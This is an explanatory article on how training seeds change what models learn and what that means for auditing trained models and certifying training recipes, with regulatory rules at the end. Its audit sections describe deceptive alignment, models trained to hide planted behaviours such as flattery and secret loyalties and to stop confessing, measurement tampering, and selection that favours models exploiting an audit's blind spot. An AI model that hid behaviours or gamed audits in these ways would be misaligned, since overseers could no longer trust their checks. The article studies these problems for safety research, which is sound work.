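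Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding a robust model. With too few models, each may mix several cues, and with too many, several models may split one useful cue between them. They saw a version of the second problem when they trained models one after another on the collages. Each new model used a different pixel of the digit instead of moving to another picture. Training all the models together worked better. When a reviewer asked whether each model might still combine simple and complex patterns, Teney and colleagues replied that they couldn't guarantee a meaningful separation, only that the models in a large enough set can't be broken down into simpler, locally independent functions.

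Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur when unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from training images. The second model can learn to recognize the unlabelled images and contradict the first model only on those. It then satisfies both parts of the loss without learning a new cue.

Many of the accuracies above also assume that someone can identify the best model. Benoit and colleagues report the model that did best on the test data. Teney and colleagues do the same, and defend this as a measure of what an ideal selection method could achieve. Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match heads to cues. Lee and colleagues, however, included the selection step, using 16 labels in most experiments.

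Some methods require less computation than others. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) object that training models to disagree on supplied examples takes a lot of computation. For DivDis, Lee and colleagues put the computation per training step at only about twice that of ordinary training, because the heads share most of the network.

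### Several routes to one goal

The closest equivalent for agents is SMERL, a method that Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *One Solution is Not All You Need*. The agent receives an extra input *z*, which the program draws at random at the start of each episode. Each value of *z* gives a separate policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out *z* from the agent's state *s*, such as its position. At each step the agent receives

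*r* + α log(*q*(*z* | *s*) / *p*(*z*))

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *p*(*z*) is the chance of drawing that *z* and *q*(*z* | *s*) is the probability the discriminator gives to it. With five equally likely values, the logarithm is about 1.6 when the discriminator is certain and right, and 0 when it can only guess. The agent gets this bonus only in episodes whose total reward is close to the best that ordinary training achieved, so a policy can't earn it by being different and useless.

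In an open arena, six SMERL policies took distinct paths to the goal, while an ordinary agent nearly always went straight there. Kumar and colleagues also trained five policies to move a simulated cheetah to a target, then disturbed one of its joints. The policy that scored best without a disturbance fell from −72 to −424 under a force of 300 units, while another scored −223 under the same force. An agent that can try each policy once and keep the best is therefore less affected by such disturbances.

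SMERL's policies differ in how they reach a goal, but not necessarily in which goal they pursue. In the yellow-line maze, the discriminator couldn't distinguish an agent that seeks lines from one that seeks yellow things if both took the same path, so SMERL would give no bonus for the difference. It could return five policies that take different routes to the line but all use the green colour channel. Kumar and colleagues note that the method is limited by how well the reward matches the designer's intention. Published examples of a version of DivDis for goals are hard to find. Such a version would need unrewarded mazes containing two objects, and a term that favours policies that choose different objects.

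### Reward models and language models

Multiple heads suit reward models because people disagree about what makes a chat model's response good. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, added 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion weights, which increased its size by only 0.03%. Each head's output includes the output of its own small, fixed random network, so the heads differ for much the same reason as models trained with different seeds. They did not add a training term that rewards disagreement between the heads.

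The method, called HyRe, uses a few comparisons labelled by a new user to weight each head in proportion to e^(−*errors*). If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five comparisons, their weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%. With one to five labelled comparisons, HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 sets of preferences.

But the heads covered only part of the range of preferences. With equal weights, they matched people's judgements of which response was more harmless 50.9% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on such judgements reached 73.3%. Lee, Williams and colleagues say that reweighting can't recover a preference outside what the heads represent, and that their training could in some settings produce heads that are all alike.

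Random differences were useful here but not in the collages, possibly because the training comparisons came from people with conflicting preferences, so no single rule fitted them all. In the collages, the digit was enough to predict every label, so a model could fit them without using the other pictures.

Daniels and colleagues made an early attempt to apply ACE to language models. They used it to detect measurement tampering, in which a system makes its measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to track. In trusted examples, good measurements and good outcomes go together, so a classifier could learn to detect either. ACE performed competitively without using the untrusted measurements that the benchmark provides. This problem is close to that of an agent with a proxy goal, but the model was trained only to classify outcomes, not to pursue them.

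### Solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches

A search for alternatives can show that a solution exists without showing how often a new seed would produce it. None of the 160 ordinary networks used the photograph in the collages, so by the earlier formula for rare outcomes the rate is probably below 2%, and it could be far lower. Training with the gradient penalty produced such a network in every repetition. That helps someone who wants a network that recognizes the photograph, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the set of models to predict the next training run.

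The problem is more serious for methods that don't train new models. *DIVERSE* (2026) starts from one trained network and adds small layers that rescale its internal activity. An evolutionary search then looks for settings for these layers that keep the network's accuracy but change its answers. This quickly finds models that perform equally well, but ordinary training might never produce any of them.

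Benoit and colleagues found that the solutions from DivDis and from the method of Pagliardini and colleagues still fitted the inductive bias of the network that learned them, although the disagreement term could have destroyed that fit. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise say they aim to find a solution among the simplest few. Training may therefore reach these alternatives if the favourite cue is missing, but this is little evidence of how often it reaches them when that cue is present.

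Researchers could check how stable an alternative solution is by continuing to train the model without the disagreement term, perhaps after shifting its weights at random, as Scimeca and colleagues did to estimate each cue's basin. They would still have to count how often the solution appears in ordinary runs.

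## Auditing one trained model or certifying the training recipe

A developer who tests a trained agent thoroughly and finds that it pursues the intended goal has evidence for a model-level claim, which is about that agent alone. A recipe-level claim is about the agents the training recipe produces, for example that at least 95% of them pursue the intended goal. When the seed affects which goal an agent learns, strong evidence for one kind of claim can be weak evidence for the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behavior may be right for one trained model and fail after retraining with a new seed.

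### What each claim needs

An auditor making a claim about one trained model needs access to that model and tests that cover the situations in which people will use it. The auditor doesn't need information about other training runs, because one model can be safe even if most models from the same recipe aren't.

To support a claim about the training recipe, a developer needs either a sample of runs or a good argument that training strongly favours one solution. Under the earlier formula for rare outcomes, a developer who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs have a property must see it in 59 runs out of 59. The developer must also choose the seeds before seeing any results. Brown and Young's forecasts are also claims about the recipe.

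The two claims lapse at different times. "Lapses" here means that the old evidence no longer supports the claim, which could still be true.

| Change | Model-level claim | Recipe-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new seed | Doesn't cover the new model | Holds |
| Further fine-tuning | Lapses | Lapses, because the recipe now has another stage |
| New version with different data or settings | Doesn't cover the new model | Lapses |
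| Use in a kind of situation the tests left out | Lapses for that situation | Lapses for that situation |

### A hypothetical audit

In a hypothetical example, a training recipe produces a bad model in 5% of runs, and an audit rejects 90% of bad models and 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are bad, and 50 of those pass the audit. Of the 9,500 good models, 9,025 pass. A model that passes is therefore bad with probability 50/9,075, or about 0.55%.

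If the developer retrains with a new seed and skips the audit, the chance of a bad model returns to 5%, because the audit reduced that chance by a factor of about nine for the first model only.

The same audit can help to estimate how often the recipe goes wrong, but not by simply counting failures. It fails 925 of the 10,000 models, or 9.25%, and about half of those are good. If *f* is the share of models that fail, *c* the share of bad models the audit catches and *a* its false alarm rate, the true rate of bad models is

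(*f* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

which here is (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5%. A developer who doesn't know *c* and *a* can't make this correction. Certifying a recipe by sampling therefore requires a well-understood audit as well as many runs.

### Whether runs converge

The example assumes that runs go wrong independently. If the 5% instead describes uncertainty about the recipe, there is a 5% chance that every run goes wrong and a 95% chance that none does. One passed audit would then lower the risk for every future run to 0.55%, and the retrained model would hardly need its own audit. In an intermediate case, where the next run has a 50% chance of sharing the audited run's outcome and is otherwise independent, its risk after one passed audit is about 2.8%.

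The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew a similar distinction in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Training has high path dependence when different runs can end in very different models, depending on the route training takes, and low path dependence when similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution. Analysing the recipe may be enough if runs converge, but otherwise someone has to examine each model.

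Hubinger was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only as a means to some other end. Such a model behaves the same in training as one with the intended goal, so Hubinger tried to work out from inductive biases which of them training would produce. Even if every seed led to the same goal, it could be the wrong one. Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is the default outcome, and the plain GRUs trained to form questions all converged on the wrong rule.

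Hubinger cited the 100 BERT models and the uneven results of reinforcement learning as evidence for high path dependence. Evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. It also includes Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would find it by drawing weights at random and keeping those that perform well. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but accepted that there is a continuum between low and high.

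The result from Mingard and colleagues doesn't show that runs converge on the same solution, though. Suppose half of the random networks that fit the training data use colour and half use shape. A training procedure that matched these proportions would also produce each kind half the time. Auditing one model would then reveal little about the next, even if the order in which the procedure learned things didn't matter.

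A companion post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, distinguishes several properties grouped under "path dependence". One is variance across runs, which determines whether an audit carries over to a new seed. Another is how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, which determines whether an early audit stays valid later in the same run. The post suggests that consistency across runs and consistency within a run might trade off against each other, but doesn't settle the question. If early audits were reliable, a developer could stop bad runs before spending much more compute on them, even if runs differed a great deal.

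One commenter on the post doubted that one answer fits all of machine learning, since some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not. The experiments support this and suggest that the answer also depends on the behaviour. All 100 BERT models misread passive sentences in the same way, but they varied widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A certificate for a training recipe therefore has to specify the behaviour it covers. The commenter also pointed out that convergence is hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs.

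The post adds that, with high path dependence, different laboratories might have to follow a safe training procedure very exactly. When the seed alone can change the outcome, copying everything except the seed isn't enough. Even copying the seed might fail, because Jordan's networks were so sensitive to a tiny change in one initial weight.

### How much a current audit catches

The 90% catch rate in the example is optimistic for language models with hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 such behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They taught each model its behaviour with either chats that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 models.

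The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses an auxiliary model to write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue. The next best, at 53.2%, builds on a technique from Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) in which the target writes the user's next message, where it may reveal something it has learned to hide as an assistant.

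If these rates applied to the hypothetical recipe, about 3.5% of models that passed an audit using ordinary chat would still be bad, as would 2.3% of those that passed an audit using the best tool, compared with 5% of unaudited models.

But the audit's catch rate varied with the behaviour, the auditor's tools and the way the model was trained. With ordinary chat, the audit found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and deference to users in only 17. When the auditor could also read conversations collected by another auditing program, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 attempts and deference in 41. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but it helped much less on models that had learned from chats. A developer who measured the catch rate on one kind of model could badly overestimate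 it for another.

The benchmark also doesn't measure two things that a certificate would need. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. There is only one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, so the results can't show whether a new seed would make the same behaviour easier or harder to find. The researchers also planted these behaviours deliberately, whereas a proxy goal arises by accident and may leave different traces.

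An audit like this can establish that a model has a particular unwanted behaviour, because auditors can confirm a correct guess with further tests. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no unwanted behaviour.

### Keeping a run that passes

If some seeds give bad models, a developer could train several and keep one that passes the audit. In the hypothetical example, the first model that passes has a 0.55% chance of being bad. The number of models that failed before it doesn't change this chance, because the rate of bad models is known and the audit is a simple pass or fail.

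When the rate at which a recipe produces bad models is unknown, the models that fail the audit are important evidence. Suppose a different recipe goes wrong in 90% of runs. The same audit would pass 18.5% of its models, and 49% of those would be bad. The developer would need five or six runs on average to get a pass, compared with about 1.1 for the better recipe. Someone who saw only the model that passed couldn't tell which recipe produced it, so a report on a selected model should include how many models the developer trained and how many failed the audit.

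Choosing the model with the highest score is riskier than taking the first one that passes, because the bad models that pass are the ones the audit is worst at detecting. Suppose one run in 200 produces a model that behaves badly in use but perfectly in every audit, while good models usually make a few mistakes. A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the best scorer has about a 39% chance of having at least one such model in the batch, and would then probably keep it. With the first model that passes, the risk is about half a percent. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the selection rule favours models that exploit the audit's flaw.

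Repeating the same audit doesn't help if it misses the same models every time. A second audit whose misses were unrelated to the first's would reduce the risk in the original example from 0.55% to about 0.06%. Developers can get some of this benefit by keeping one audit out of the selection process and using it only on the chosen model.

Training directly against an audit is a stronger form of selection. Sheshadri and colleagues did this by collecting conversations in which a model confessed to its behaviours, rewriting the answers to remove the confession, and training on the result. The models then confessed far less often, including on new prompts, but they still had the behaviours.

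### When the audit is a mathematical proof

For small networks, an audit can go as far as a proof. In local robustness verification, a program tries to prove that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a limit ε, the property is

argmax *f*(*x*′) = argmax *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε

where argmax picks the class with the highest score and the condition on *x*′ means that no pixel changes by more than ε. A network's certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the program finds a proof.

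Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this share depends on the seed. They trained ten small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Only the seed differed within each group, and training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy. They tried to verify each network on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. To check whether seeds that did well on some images also did well on others, they compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. The table includes all three values of ε for the digits and three of the six for Mars.

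| Images | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

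The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so these differences were almost undetectable from accuracy alone. Even a proof about one network, which is as certain as a model-level claim can be, provides very little information about the next network trained with the same recipe.

The spread depends partly on the choice of ε. For the digits, mean certified robustness falls by about 30 points each time ε rises by 0.001. If each network has its own limit on the change it can withstand, a difference of about 0.001 between networks, or a seventh of the limit, would be enough to produce the spread at ε = 0.007. Some of the variation may also come from how quickly the program can verify a network, since a proof that takes more than five minutes doesn't count.

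The correlation for Mars may be low because the seeds differed little in the first place, rather than because robust seeds lose their advantage on new images. With 100 images, test noise alone could give a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, and the seeds differed by only 5.9 points at an ε of 0.0006. At 0.0009, where the seeds differed more, the correlation was much higher. A correlation of 0.311 over ten networks is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

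Based on these correlations, a developer who chose the most robust digit network could expect it to keep nearly all of its lead on the other 50 images, and the most robust Mars network at 0.0006 to keep about a third. But both halves of the images come from the same collection, and a seed that does well on familiar data can do badly on another kind, as the speech-recognition model did.

Le and Cao consider the argument that a developer can simply choose the best seed, because verification concerns a specific network and not its architecture. They object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation, and that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. These objections are persuasive for robustness on new images, which choosing the best seed can exaggerate. They don't affect the proofs, because a network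 that provably gives the same answer around a particular image does so however the developer chose it.

Papers in this field usually claim that one training recipe produces more robust networks than another. Le and Cao looked at 11 such papers and found that none reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of the papers was 9.85 points, less than the highest standard deviation in either of Le and Cao's own experiments. This comparison casts doubt on the claimed improvements but doesn't refute them, because Le and Cao trained small networks with an ordinary loss, and methods designed for robustness may vary less from seed to seed.

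### Rules for retrained and similar models

Regulators face the same choice when a developer changes a model they have already reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The statute, 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, doesn't mention random seeds, but it allows a later change without a new submission if the change "is consistent with" the plan.

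The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version specifies that the validation should include "pre-defined acceptance criteria". It gives "re-training failure" and failure to meet the performance criteria as examples of deviations from a plan. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new submission.

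This approach combines the two kinds of assurance. The FDA reviews a procedure in advance, as in certifying a recipe, but every modified model still has to pass its own tests. Protection against a bad seed depends on the criteria for those tests. Any of the eye-disease models of D'Amour and colleagues could have passed under a plan that specified only the standard test, but adding a test on images from the new type of camera might have caught the worst.

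The statute also limits which version of a device can be used to clear others. Manufacturers can get some devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, but they may use only the version that the FDA cleared or approved "prior to changes made under the predetermined change control plan" for the comparison. A retrained version can't serve as the standard for other devices merely because it met the plan's criteria.

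The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, relies more on similarity between models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code must normally have independent outsiders evaluate such a model. They don't have to if it is a "similarly safe or safer model", which the code defines by comparison with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

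- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- Its scores on light-weight tests of capability are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is greater.

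None of these conditions mentions seeds, and two runs of an underspecified recipe could easily meet the second. If the runs learned different goals, that would be a difference in propensities, which counts only if someone knows about it or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. The comparison is therefore weakest when the seed strongly affects which goal is learned. But the code also requires developers to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", and evidence that earlier runs of the recipe had diverged could count as reasonable grounds, so a regulator could read the text either way.

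The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a "similar model" as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". When two models come from separate runs of the same training recipe, the experiments support that assumption much better for capabilities than for propensities. The glossary also lists "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions" as one way to show that results are sound, but this repeats the tests on one model without repeating its training.

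The code is stricter about changes to a model already in use. Developers must update their report on the model if its propensities change materially, for example through further post-training. They must also update it if a serious incident or near miss, even one involving only "a similar model", casts real doubt on their case that the risks are acceptable. A failure in one training run could therefore require a developer to reconsider models from other runs. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the case would no longer hold. A developer who knew that a recipe was sensitive to the seed could list retraining as one of them.
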